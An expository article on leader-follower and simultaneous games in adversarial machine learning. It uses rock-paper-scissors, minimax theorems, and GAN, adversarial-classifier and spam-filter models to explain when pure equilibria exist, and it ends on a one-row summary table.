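# Leader-follower games in adversarial machine learning, and learning games without a pure equilibrium

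## Order of moves and equilibrium, shown on rock-paper-scissors

Adversarial machine learning studies models that face opponents. Sometimes the opponent is an outsider, such as an attacker who slightly alters an image so that a classifier misclassifies it. Often it is a second model trained alongside the first. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces fake images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In other setups, a prover writes solutions and a verifier learns to catch the bad ones.

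Game theory models such contests as games in which each player has a set of pure strategies, meaning single definite choices (one action, or one setting of a network's weights), and a payoff that depends on what both players choose. If both players choose at once and neither may randomise, some games have no stable outcome. Many researchers therefore let one player, the leader, commit to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, observe it and respond. Others keep simultaneous play but let the players randomise, and a third group studies what training algorithms do without assuming that they converge. Rock-paper-scissors shows why these researchers disagree, with numbers small enough to check by hand.

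### Nine cells and no resting place

The table gives the row player's loss. A win counts as a loss of −1.

| Row player ↓ / column player → | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Paper | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scissors | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum because the column player gains whatever the row player loses. A single table of the row player's losses therefore covers both players. The row player tries to make the loss small, and the column player tries to make it large. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses the same convention. Other texts list the row player's winnings instead, which only flips the signs.

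In every cell of the table, at least one player would do better by switching. In a draw, either player could win by switching to paper against rock, scissors against paper, or rock against scissors. In the other six cells, the loser would rather have played something else. Suppose the row player has rock and the column player has paper. The row player would switch to scissors, and the column player, now losing, would switch to rock. The row player would then switch to paper, the column player to scissors, the row player to rock, and the column player to paper, which returns them to the starting cell. This loop passes through all six decisive cells, and learning algorithms that respond to each other's last move can go round it too.

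A player's best response is an optimal choice given what the other player has chosen. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, and it is pure if neither player randomises. Rock-paper-scissors has no pure Nash equilibrium because, for every pair of moves, at least one player could do better by switching.

### What going first costs

Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, introduces the game with an unfair offer: let's play, and you go first. If the row player must name a throw before the column player chooses, it loses 1 whichever throw it names. In symbols, with $M(i,j)$ for the entry in row $i$ and column $j$,

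$$\min_i \max_j M(i,j) = 1 .$$

The player on the outside of the formula moves first, and the inner player sees that move and responds. If the column player goes first instead, the row player can always hold the entry to −1, so $\max_j \min_i M(i,j) = -1$ and it is now the column player who loses 1. The difference between the two numbers,

$$\min_i \max_j M(i,j) - \max_j \min_i M(i,j) = 1 - (-1) = 2,$$

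is the duality gap. It measures how much the result of a zero-sum game depends on who moves first.

The gap can never be negative, because a player who moves second can ignore the other's move and play whatever it would have played first. A zero-sum game therefore has no first-mover advantage, though moving first can be as good as moving second.

A leader-follower version of the game has a solution even with pure strategies only. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment given that the follower will best-respond, together with that response. Here, rock followed by paper is an equilibrium, and so are the other two commitments with their best responses, since all three lose. Any finite game has such a pure-strategy equilibrium, because the leader can work out the follower's reply to each option and choose the option with the best outcome for itself. This is a large part of the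 appeal of leader-follower formulations. But the leader in this equilibrium loses every round and would do better if it could switch moves after the follower replies.

### Committing to odds

The game changes when the leader can commit to a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over pure strategies. In Roughgarden's description, the leader picks a distribution, the follower picks a response, and then the leader's throw is drawn at random from that distribution.

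Suppose the row player leads and announces rock half the time, with paper and scissors a quarter each. The follower plays paper. The leader loses 1 with probability one half, wins 1 with probability one quarter, and draws otherwise, for an expected loss of 1/4. That is already much better than 1. To find the best odds, write $x_R, x_P, x_S$ for the three probabilities. The leader's expected loss is

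- $x_S - x_P$ if the follower plays rock,
- $x_R - x_S$ if it plays paper,
- $x_P - x_R$ if it plays scissors.

These three numbers always add up to zero, so the largest, which the follower will pick, cannot be below zero. The leader can bring it down to zero only by making all three zero, which means giving each throw a probability of one third. The same argument works with the column player as leader, so both orders of play give an expected result of 0, and the duality gap has gone from 2 to 0.

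All of this assumes that the follower sees the leader's probabilities but not the move drawn from them. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that committing to a mixed strategy is different from randomising over which pure strategy to commit to. In the second case, the follower sees which strategy was drawn before it acts. A rock-paper-scissors leader who picks a move at random and then reveals it before the follower moves loses 1 every time, as before. The same distinction applies to deployed models. A company that randomly draws one of several classifiers for each query has committed to a mixed strategy. If it instead draws one classifier at the start and leaves it running where attackers can probe it, it has committed to a pure strategy, and the randomness protects it very little.

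Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2017), in *An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks*, use rock-paper-scissors to argue for randomised generators. The minimising player's best pure strategy has a worst-case loss of 1, while its best mixed strategy has a worst-case loss of 0. A pure strategy is a mixed strategy with all its weight on one choice, so in any game, allowing the leader to mix can lower the leader's best worst-case loss or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

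### What guarantees an equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors was an easy case because of its symmetry. Three theorems cover much wider ground, and each needs its own conditions.

The oldest such result is von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. It applies to any zero-sum game in which each player has finitely many pure strategies. If both players can mix, min max equals max min, and this common value is the value of the game. Roughgarden derives the result from linear programming, the problem of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The leader looks for probabilities $x_i$ and the smallest number $v$ such that its expected loss against each of the follower's pure strategies is at most $v$. Checking pure replies is enough because, once the leader's probabilities are fixed, some pure reply does as well as any mixture. The other player's problem, when it leads, is the dual linear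 program, and by a standard theorem the two programs have the same optimal value. The proof also gives an efficient method for finding the strategies.

When the two values are equal, the players' best commitments form a Nash equilibrium. Whatever the opponent does, the row player's best commitment ensures that it loses at most this value, and the column player's ensures that it gains at least this value, so neither can improve by switching. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game consists of two such strategies. An equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the gap is zero, provided that optimal commitments exist, as they do in finite games.

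The leader-follower and simultaneous versions of a zero-sum game therefore agree whenever the game has a Nash equilibrium, as *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2022) notes. Both give the same game value and the same strategy for the leader, but the follower's strategy can differ. If the leader plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, every follower strategy is a best response, including always playing rock. But that pair of strategies is not a Nash equilibrium, because in simultaneous play the first player would switch to paper.

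Nash dropped the zero-sum condition and allowed any finite number of players. In these general-sum games, one player's gain need not be another's loss. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every such game with finitely many pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. He had published a first proof in 1950 in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*. The 1951 proof uses a rule that adjusts any set of mixed strategies. The rule calculates how much each player would gain by switching to each pure strategy, then shifts weight towards the strategies with positive gains. If both players choose rock, for example, each would gain 1 by switching to paper, so the rule moves both to half rock and half paper. The rule is a continuous map from the set of mixed strategies into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point unchanged.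 At that point no player can gain by switching, because otherwise the rule would have changed the weights.

Nash's theorem doesn't provide a method for finding an equilibrium. Von Neumann's theorem comes with a fast algorithm, but finding even one equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is PPAD-complete. Conitzer reports that computer scientists generally give up on finding an efficient algorithm for problems in this class.

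Sion's theorem is the one that speaks most directly to neural networks, whose weights vary continuously. Let one player choose $x$ to minimise $f(x,y)$ and the other choose $y$ to maximise it. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, showed that the two orders of play give the same value, without any randomising, under three conditions:

1. Both sets of choices are convex (they contain every point between any two of their points), and at least one is compact, which for finitely many parameters means closed and bounded.
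2. The function is quasi-convex in $x$ and quasi-concave in $y$. That is, for any fixed $y$ the values of $x$ that keep $f$ below a given level form a convex set, and likewise for the values of $y$ that keep it above one.
3. The function has no jumps in the wrong direction: it is lower semicontinuous in $x$ and upper semicontinuous in $y$. Every continuous function passes.

If both sets are compact, the players can attain the common value at a pure Nash equilibrium. The most familiar special case is a convex-concave function, which is bowl-shaped for the minimiser and dome-shaped for the maximiser.

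A pursuit game shows why the second condition matters. The pursuer picks a point $x$ between 0 and 1 to minimise $(x-y)^2$, and the evader picks a point $y$ in the same range to maximise it. The function is convex (a bowl) in both choices, but the condition requires it to be concave (a dome) in the evader's choice. If the evader commits first, the pursuer picks the same point and the result is 0. If the pursuer commits first, its best choice is the middle, the evader picks an end, and the result is 1/4. The results differ by 1/4, so there is no pure equilibrium, even though each player has a continuum of options. If the evader instead picks each end with probability 1/2 and the pursuer stays in the middle, both orders of play give 1/4. Only the evader has to mix, because a player loses nothing by playing a pure strategy when the objective is convex in a minimiser's choice or concave in a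 maximiser's.

Sion's theorem also implies that a zero-sum game over network weights has a mixed equilibrium if the weights stay in a closed and bounded region and the loss is continuous. To show this, we apply the theorem to distributions over weights instead of to the weights themselves. The expected loss is linear in each player's distribution, and hence both convex and concave. Papers often credit Nash with this result, as Grnarova and colleagues do, but his theorem covers finite sets of choices, and the sets here are continuous. Sion's theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the equilibrium or the number of networks the mixture needs.

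### When going first pays

Outside zero-sum games, moving first can be an advantage. In the next table, each cell lists the row player's payoff and then the column player's, and both players now want large payoffs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the two players choose simultaneously, the row player does better with Up whatever the column player does (2 rather than 1, or 4 rather than 3). The column player can work this out and plays Left. (Up, Left) is the only Nash equilibrium, and the row player gets 2 there.

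Now suppose the row player moves first and commits to Down. The follower would get 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so it plays Right and the leader gets 3. The leader gains from this commitment even though Down gives it a lower payoff than Up in every column. The commitment must be binding. If the row player only announced Down, it would want to switch to Up and get 4 once the follower had settled on Right. The follower would anticipate this and play Left.

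The leader can do better still by mixing, playing Up with probability $p$ and Down otherwise. The follower then expects $p$ from Left and $1-p$ from Right, so Right is a best response as long as $p$ is at most one half. The leader's expected payoff when the follower plays Right is $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$, which reaches its maximum of 3.5 at $p = 1/2$. But the follower is indifferent at that point, and if it chose Left the leader would get only 1.5. Conitzer works through the same game with each of the row player's payoffs lowered by one, and notes that the leader can get as close to the maximum as it likes by playing Down with probability slightly above one half. The usual convention assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the resulting solution is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

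*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) lets the follower fall short of its best payoff by up to some margin and assumes that it errs in whichever way hurts the leader most. If the margin here is 0.1, the even mix is risky. The leader can shift to 45% Up and 55% Down, which makes Left worse than Right for the follower by 0.1, enough to rule Left out. The leader then gets 3.45, which is 0.05 less than the even mix gives when the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor. The paper proves that, except in degenerate games, this loss goes to zero as the margin does, but also that computing the leader's best robust strategy is intractable in general. In machine learning, the follower is usually a network still in training, which will rarely have found its exact best response, so there is some reason to doubt the convention about ties there.

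When the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium. It can commit to its own equilibrium strategy, and the follower's reply will be at least as good for it as in the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the leader does worse only when it must commit to a pure strategy.

Commitment can also determine which of several equilibria the players reach. *Game-theoretic View on GAN Dynamics* (Daskalakis, Feng and colleagues, 2018) describes two friends who want to see a film together but prefer different ones. If they go together, the friend whose preferred film they see gets 7 and the other gets 4. If they split up, both get 0. The game has two pure equilibria and a mixed one, in which the friends often end up at different films and each gets only about 2.5 on average. If the first friend buys a ticket to their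 preferred film and says so, the second follows, and both do better than in the mixed equilibrium.

The idea goes back to the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied two firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. In the simplest version, production is free and the price is 1 minus total output. If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If one can commit first, it produces 1/2 and the other's best response is 1/4, so the leader earns 1/8 and the follower 1/16. The leader deliberately overproduces, and its commitment must be binding, because once the follower has chosen 1/4, the leader would earn more by cutting back to 3/8.

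Computer scientists asked much later how to compute such commitments. Gan and colleagues trace the theory to Conitzer and Sandholm's work of 2006. For each of the follower's pure replies, the method for mixed commitments finds the strategy that gives the leader the highest payoff among those to which that reply is a best response. It then picks the best of these strategies. In the two-by-two game, the leader can get at most 2 while keeping Left a best response and at most 3.5 while keeping Right one, so the best commitment gives the leader 3.5. Each subproblem is a linear program, so the computation is fast, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is not. This is an advantage of the leader-follower formulation, but it applies only to games small enough to write down as a table, and the possible settings of a network's weights are too many to tabulate.

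### Two training objectives

Machine learning researchers usually write their games in the same min max notation. For adversarial training of a classifier with weights $\theta$ the standard objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big].$$

Here $x$ is an input such as an image, $y$ is its correct label, $\ell$ is the classifier's loss, and $\delta$ is a change to the input no larger than a budget $\varepsilon$. The goal is to find the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss when an attacker changes every input in the most damaging way the budget allows. In this formula, the classifier leads and the attacker follows, because the attacker picks $\delta$ after $\theta$ is fixed. The duality gap of this game is how much the attacker gains from knowing the weights before it attacks.

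For a GAN with generator $G_u$ and discriminator $D_v$, Grnarova and colleagues write

$$\min_u \max_v \; \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D_v(x)\big] + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D_v(G_u(z))\big)\big].$$

The first average runs over real data, the second over random noise $z$ that the generator turns into fakes, and $D_v$ outputs the probability that its input is real. The goal is to find the generator whose fakes are hardest to tell from real data, even for the discriminator best at detecting them. A discriminator that always assigns probability 1 to the correct answer raises the objective to 0. One that always outputs $\tfrac12$ gives $\log \tfrac12$, about −0.69, and since this discriminator is always available, no generator can push the inner maximum below that value. A popular variant, the Wasserstein GAN, drops the logarithms and uses the difference between the discriminator's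 average scores for real and fake data.

The theorems for the games above don't carry over to network weights, although both objectives look like those games. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that a typical GAN objective is not convex-concave in the parameters of the two networks, so the minimax theorem does not apply, and there may be several equilibria with different values or none. Even a small GAN can have the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors.

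In practice engineers train such pairs by some form of gradient descent ascent (GDA). For a shared objective $f(x,y)$ and a step size $\eta$, one player steps down the gradient and the other steps up:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, \nabla_x f(x_t, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\, \nabla_y f(x_t, y_t).$$

These updates are simultaneous because both players step from the same old parameters. With alternating updates, the second player responds to the first player's new parameters, so $x_{t+1}$ replaces $x_t$ in the second formula. In either version, each player takes a small step in response to the opponent's current parameters, whereas the inner maximum in both objectives represents a complete best response.

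## Learning games that have no pure equilibrium, and some that do

Sion's theorem requires an objective that is quasi-convex in the minimising player's choice, and a network with two hidden units is enough to break that condition. Take a network that receives a number $t$ and outputs

$$a_1 \max(0,\, b_1 t) + a_2 \max(0,\, b_2 t).$$

With $a_1 = b_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = b_2 = -1$, the output is $t$. Swapping the two units gives $a_1 = b_1 = -1$ and $a_2 = b_2 = 1$, and the network computes the same function. Halfway between these two settings all four weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input. If the task is to reproduce $t$, both settings have zero loss but their midpoint doesn't, so the set of weights with low loss is not convex. Larger networks have many such symmetries, on both the maximising and minimising sides.

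A game with bounded weights and a continuous loss has a mixed equilibrium even when it has no pure one. But a mixed equilibrium is a distribution over networks, and an ordinary training run returns one network. The random noise that a GAN's generator takes as input doesn't make its strategy mixed, because the noise varies the image while the weights stay fixed, and the discriminator plays against everything those weights can produce. An ordinary training run can therefore end at an equilibrium only if the game has a pure one.

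### Rock-paper-scissors as a GAN

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, raised the possibility that the lack of an equilibrium causes some of the instability in GAN training. They wrote that standard game theory could not settle the matter, because GANs need a pure equilibrium and some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have none. They added in a footnote that such counterexamples are easy to turn into toy GANs.

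In one such conversion, the real data are three points, numbered 0, 1 and 2, each with probability one third. There are three generators and three discriminators. Generator $i$ always outputs point $i$. Discriminator $j$ gives point $j$ a score of 0, the next point 1 and the point after that −1, with point 0 following point 2.

| | Score of point 0 | Score of point 1 | Score of point 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
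| Discriminator 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Discriminator 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Discriminator 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

As in a Wasserstein GAN, the objective is the mean score of the data minus the score of the generated point. Every discriminator gives the data a mean score of 0, so the objective is the negative of the generated point's score. Against the three discriminators in order, the objective is 0, 1 and −1 for generator 0; −1, 0 and 1 for generator 1; and 1, −1 and 0 for generator 2. These are the rows of the rock-paper-scissors table, with point 0 as rock, point 1 as paper and point 2 as scissors, so the toy GAN has no pure equilibrium either.

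None of the three generators can produce all three points, but the game would still have no pure equilibrium if we added a fourth that outputs each point a third of the time and so reproduces the data perfectly. This fourth generator makes the objective 0 against every discriminator. Against any one of the three discriminators, though, the generator player would do better by always outputting the point with score 1, which lowers the objective to −1. The game has a pure equilibrium only if we also add a discriminator that gives all points the same score.

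Arora and colleagues' examples place three data points at equal distances around a circle. In the first, the generator outputs a single point, and the discriminator is a narrow bump, with scores close to 1 near its centre and close to 0 elsewhere. The generator's best response is to place its point at the centre of the bump, where the objective is at most about 1/3 − 1, or −2/3. The discriminator's best response is to centre the bump on a data point far from the generator's point, which raises the objective to about 1/3. No pair of choices is a best response for both players, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

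Their second example gives the generator three points to place and the discriminator three bumps. This game has a pure equilibrium, in which each player covers all three data points. But Arora and colleagues prove that if the generator starts with its three points on the same data point and the players take turns best-responding, they never reach this equilibrium or settle anywhere else. The bumps go to the two data points that the generator has left uncovered, and one of those receives at least two bumps, so the generator moves all three of its points there. Arora and colleagues liken this to mode collapse, in which a GAN's generator produces only one or a few kinds of output. They also show that an approximate pure equilibrium exists when the generator is a large enough network built from a mixture of smaller ones.

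### A smooth game with the same problem

The best-known smooth counterexample is even simpler. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, let one player choose any real number $x$ to minimise

$$f(x,y) = \sin(x+y)$$

while the other chooses any real number $y$ to maximise it. They prove that this game has no pure Nash equilibrium, not even a local one, meaning a pair from which neither player can gain by a small change. Every global equilibrium is also a local one, so it is enough to rule out the local kind. The proof takes two steps:

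1. At a local equilibrium the slope must be zero for both players. Both slopes equal $\cos(x+y)$, so $\sin(x+y)$ must be either 1 or −1.
2. The minimiser's second derivative must not be negative, and the maximiser's must not be positive. But both second derivatives equal $-\sin(x+y)$. Where the sine is 1, both are −1, so the minimiser is on top of a hill and any small step lowers the objective. Where the sine is −1, both are 1, and the maximiser is at the bottom of a valley.

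The objective depends only on the sum of the two choices, so whichever player moves second can set it to any value from −1 to 1. If the minimiser commits first the result is 1, and if the maximiser commits first it is −1, so the duality gap is 2, as in rock-paper-scissors. Mixed strategies also close the gap here. If the minimiser picks 0 or $\pi$ with equal probability, the expected result is 0 whatever $y$ is, and the maximiser can guarantee 0 in the same way.

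The first step of the proof assumes that both players can move in either direction. If $x$ and $y$ must lie between 0 and 1, then $x=0$, $y=1$ is a pure equilibrium, because $\sin(y)$ is largest at $y=1$ when $x$ is 0, and $\sin(x+1)$ is smallest at $x=0$ when $y$ is 1. Limits on the weights can therefore create equilibria at the edge of the permitted region that the game without limits lacks.

### Gaussian data and a generator that is too narrow

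Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, looked for counterexamples with standard GAN objectives, rather than the sine function or rock-paper-scissors, which no one would use to train a GAN. In their main theorem, the data follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation $\sigma > 1$ in every direction. The generator is linear, taking standard Gaussian noise $z$ and outputting $Wz + u$. The shift $u$ is free, but the matrix $W$ may not stretch any direction by a factor of more than 1, so the output always spreads less widely than the data. The cap on $W$ represents the regularisation that engineers impose on real generators, which also limits what they can produce.

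Under these assumptions, Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that there is no pure Nash equilibrium for three kinds of GAN:

- f-GANs, a family that includes the original GAN, with an unrestricted discriminator and as many dimensions of noise as of data. The proof needs a mild condition on the objective, which the original GAN meets.
- The second-order Wasserstein GAN, which measures the mismatch between two distributions by the squared distance that probability has to travel from one to the other. With a quadratic discriminator, this game has no local equilibrium either.
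- The ordinary Wasserstein GAN, when the data and the noise are one-dimensional.

The reason is much the same in all three. Real data are more spread out than the fakes, so a point far from the centre is more likely to be real, and the best discriminator gives such points high scores. The generator cannot widen its output to reach them, but it can shift all of its output to one side, which improves its result against the discriminator that was optimal before the shift.

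The second-order Wasserstein GAN in one dimension shows this in numbers. Let the data have standard deviation 2, let the generator output $wz+u$ with $|w| \le 1$, and let moving a point by a distance $d$ cost $d^2/2$. The best generator has $w=1$ and $u=0$, and its mismatch with the data is 1/2. If we compute the best discriminator against this generator and hold it fixed, the objective for any other generator is

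$$1 - \frac{w^2 + u^2}{2}.$$

At $w=1$, $u=0$ the objective is 1/2, which equals the true mismatch. But $u=0$ maximises the objective over $u$, and the generator is trying to minimise it. Shifting the output by 3 lowers the objective to −4, although the true mismatch rises to 5, and larger shifts lower the objective without limit. A discriminator that could respond would detect the shift immediately. The best generator here is the leader's choice in a Stackelberg equilibrium, and it is a good choice only while the discriminator can reply.

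Farnia and Ozdaglar's proof for the general case uses the same argument. In any pure equilibrium the discriminator must be optimal against the generator, so they fix the optimal discriminator for an arbitrary generator and treat the objective as a function of $u$ alone. For f-GANs the objective is strictly concave in $u$, and for the second-order Wasserstein GAN it curves downwards in at least one direction. In both cases the objective has no minimum, because $u$ can take any value. The theorem does not extend to deep generators or to real images, which Farnia and Ozdaglar studied with an experiment instead.

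### Freezing the discriminator

They trained three types of GAN: a Wasserstein GAN with weight clipping, which keeps every discriminator weight in a small interval; a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, which penalises a discriminator that is too steep; and an original GAN with spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input. They trained each type for 200,000 generator iterations on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. If the trained pair had been a local equilibrium, this extra training could not have lowered the objective, and they expected the images to stay as good or improve.

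In all six cases the objective fell and the images degraded. With spectral normalisation, the objective began falling immediately and the images became unrecognisable. We would expect this from the Gaussian example, because a generator trained against a fixed discriminator learns to produce outputs that score highly, whether or not they look like data.

The fall in the objective is the stronger part of the evidence, because images could get worse even at an equilibrium. If the discriminator gave every image the same score, for instance, changing the images would not change the objective, and noise in training might ruin them. But the objective could not fall in that case. Since it did fall, the trained pairs were not local equilibria.

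These games may still have had an equilibrium. Training may have stopped close to one without reaching it, and even a small miss can let the objective fall a long way. In the game $f(x,y) = xy$, for example, the only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. If training stops with $y$ at 0.01 and we freeze it there, the minimiser can lower the objective without limit by making $x$ more negative. Farnia and Ozdaglar claim only that GANs which train successfully may end at points that are not Nash equilibria, and they propose a weaker notion, the proximal equilibrium, that allows the discriminator a limited reply. Their experiment dates from 2020 and used DCGAN, a convolutional design from 2015, so it is evidence about the GANs of that period.

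### A classifier and an attacker who pays

The main negative result for adversarial attacks on classifiers comes from *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020). A defender chooses a deterministic classifier that sorts points into two classes, and an attacker who knows the true labels may move each point by at most a distance $\varepsilon$. The attacker's payoff is the classifier's error rate minus a penalty, which is a weight $\lambda$ times either the share of points it moves or the average distance it moves them. Pinot and colleagues prove that if both classes have some examples in every part of the space, this game has no pure Nash equilibrium for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

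Suppose the points lie on a line and the classifier labels everything to the right of 0 as positive. An attacker that is penalized for each move will only move points that it can push across the boundary. It therefore takes the positive points within $\varepsilon$ to the right of 0 and moves them to the left of 0, or onto the boundary itself if the penalty grows with distance. The strip between 0 and $\varepsilon$ then contains only the negative points that were there from the start, so the defender would do better to label the strip negative. That moves the boundary, and the attacker would change its attack.

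The result can hold only for data on which the most accurate classifier uses both labels, because the argument requires a decision boundary to attack. If one class is so common everywhere that the most accurate classifier gives every point the same label, no attack can change its predictions, and that classifier and an attacker who does nothing form a pure equilibrium.

The penalty matters more, because Pinot and colleagues show that without it the game can have a pure equilibrium, which they call trivial. Suppose the two classes are equally common and form two bell curves of the same width, one on each side of 0, and the attacker shifts every point by the full $\varepsilon$ towards the other class. As long as $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the distance from each curve's centre to 0, the shifted curves still cross at 0, so the defender has no reason to move the boundary from there. The attacker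 can't do better either, since it has already pushed every point within reach across the boundary. Most of its moves shift points that are too far away to cross, so those moves cause no errors by themselves. But they refill the strip beside the boundary with points of the right class, which gives the defender no reason to change its labels there. With even a small penalty for each move, the attacker would not make these moves, and the equilibrium would disappear.

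Pinot and colleagues consider it unrealistic to let an attacker change inputs without penalty, because an attacker on a self-driving car, for example, would have to alter every image the camera might receive. But the usual objective of adversarial training has no such penalty and only limits the size of the change, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The theorem also measures loss by counting errors, whereas training uses a smooth loss.

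Pinot and colleagues draw two conclusions from the theorem. The first is that an attack designed to work on any classifier is always strictly worse than one tailored to a known classifier, which means the duality gap is positive. The lack of an equilibrium implies this only if both players have optimal commitments, which is not guaranteed when there are infinitely many classifiers. The second is that no deterministic classifier is robust to every attack. After the defender retrains against one attack, a different attack becomes optimal, so adversarial training never settles on a classifier. There may still be a classifier with the lowest worst-case error, and the leader-follower formulation aims to find it. Pinot and colleagues leave open whether their game has an equilibrium when both players can randomise.

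### Games with a pure equilibrium

The oldest positive result for GANs is that a Nash equilibrium exists when the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly. In this equilibrium, the generator does so and the discriminator gives every input the same output, which in the original GAN is a probability of 1/2. The discriminator cannot improve because the real and generated data are identically distributed, and the generator cannot improve because the discriminator treats all inputs alike. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove this for f-GANs and Wasserstein GANs in general.

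They don't think the result matters much in practice, because the training data are a finite sample and a generator that reproduces the sample exactly has only memorised it. Regularised generators usually cannot reproduce the sample exactly, and in their own experiments they never saw the estimated mismatch reach zero. The equilibrium is also weak, since every generator is a best response to a constant discriminator, so the generator can change without affecting its payoff.

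But a generator that falls short of the data does not always rule out an equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar reverse the assumptions of their theorem, giving the data a standard deviation below 1 and forbidding $W$ to shrink any direction by a factor of less than 1. The generator's output is now too wide where before it was too narrow, and the Wasserstein GANs of both orders have a pure equilibrium. In the one-dimensional example, let the data have standard deviation 1/2 and let $|w|$ be at least 1. The best generator is again $w=1$, $u=0$, but with the best discriminator against it held fixed, the objective is now

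$$-\frac{1}{8} + \frac{w^2+u^2}{4}.$$

This function is bowl-shaped, and its lowest permitted point is $w=1$, $u=0$. The discriminator gives its highest scores to points near the centre, because real data cluster there more tightly than the fakes. The generator's output is already centred and as narrow as the constraint allows, so changing it would not improve the generator's score. In both versions, the generator cannot match the data and its best setting is the same.

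The most detailed positive result for classifiers predates GANs. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) studies a game between a spam filter and the people who send email, treating all senders, honest or not, as a single player. The game is "static" because both sides move at once. The learner chooses the weights of a linear classifier over message features, and the sender chooses altered versions of the training messages. Each player's cost combines a loss that depends on how the filter scores the altered messages with a regulariser, which penalises large weights for the learner and large alterations for the sender. The game is general-sum because a spammer's profit is not simply the email provider's loss, and because a message can matter more to one player than to the other.

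At least one pure equilibrium exists under three conditions:

1. Both losses are smooth, convex functions of the filter's score.
2. Both regularisers are smooth and strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at no less than some fixed rate.
3. Both players choose from sets that are convex, closed and bounded.

Together these make each player's cost convex in that player's own choice, the general-sum counterpart of a convex-concave objective. The linear classifier is essential because its score, a weighted sum of features, is linear in the weights when the messages are fixed and in the features when the weights are fixed, whereas a deep network's score is not linear in either.

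The conditions also exclude a sender who only wants to maximise the learner's loss. Like the evader in the pursuit game, that sender would minimise a dome-shaped function, the negative of the learner's convex loss. Brückner and colleagues suggest giving the sender a mirror image of the learner's loss instead. Let $s$ be the filter's score for a message, positive when the classification is correct. If the learner's loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, the sender's is $\log(1+e^{s})$. The sender's loss rises as the learner's falls, so their interests are still opposed, but both losses are convex.

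Existence alone is of limited use in a general-sum game. If there are two equilibria and each player follows a different one, Brückner and colleagues point out, both can end up with arbitrarily high costs. In a zero-sum game this can't happen, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. They therefore look for conditions under which the equilibrium is unique, and find three more. The two losses must have the same curvature at every score, as the mirrored pair does. Either each message must have equal weight for both players, or the cost of altering one message must not depend on how the sender alters the others. And regularisation must be strong enough:

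$$\rho_L\, \rho_S > \frac{\tau^2 \sum_i c_{L,i}\, c_{S,i}}{\lambda_L \lambda_S}.$$

Here $L$ is the learner and $S$ the sender, $\rho$ is the strength of a player's regulariser, $\lambda$ is the regulariser's smallest curvature, and $c_i$ is the weight a player gives to message $i$, with each player's weights adding up to 1. $\tau$ is the largest possible size of half the sum of the two losses' slopes. For the mirrored pair, $\tau$ is below 1/2, so with $n$ equally weighted messages and regularisers of curvature 1, the equilibrium is unique if the product of the two strengths is at least $1/(4n)$. If the sender's regulariser only weakly penalises altering messages, the learner must regularise more heavily to meet this condition.

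Such conditions are easy to get wrong. Brückner and Scheffer had published a uniqueness theorem in 2009, and Kanzow found a flaw in its proof. The proof showed that two matrices each have only eigenvalues with positive real parts, and concluded that their sum does too. That step fails for

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 10 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

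since 1 is the only eigenvalue of each, while their sum has eigenvalues 12 and −8. The 2012 conditions come from a new proof. They also assume that neither player sees the other's choice, and Brückner and colleagues recommend a leader-follower model when the sender can study the filter first.

### The assumption that decides each case

An engineer can check the spam-filter conditions on paper before training anything. Deep GANs have no comparable test, because it is usually unknown in advance whether a generator can reproduce its data or, if it can't, how it will fall short. In the small games, one can identify the assumption that determines whether a pure equilibrium exists.

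| Game | Pure equilibrium? | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Three-point GAN | No | No generator reproduces the data and no discriminator scores all points alike; adding both creates an equilibrium |
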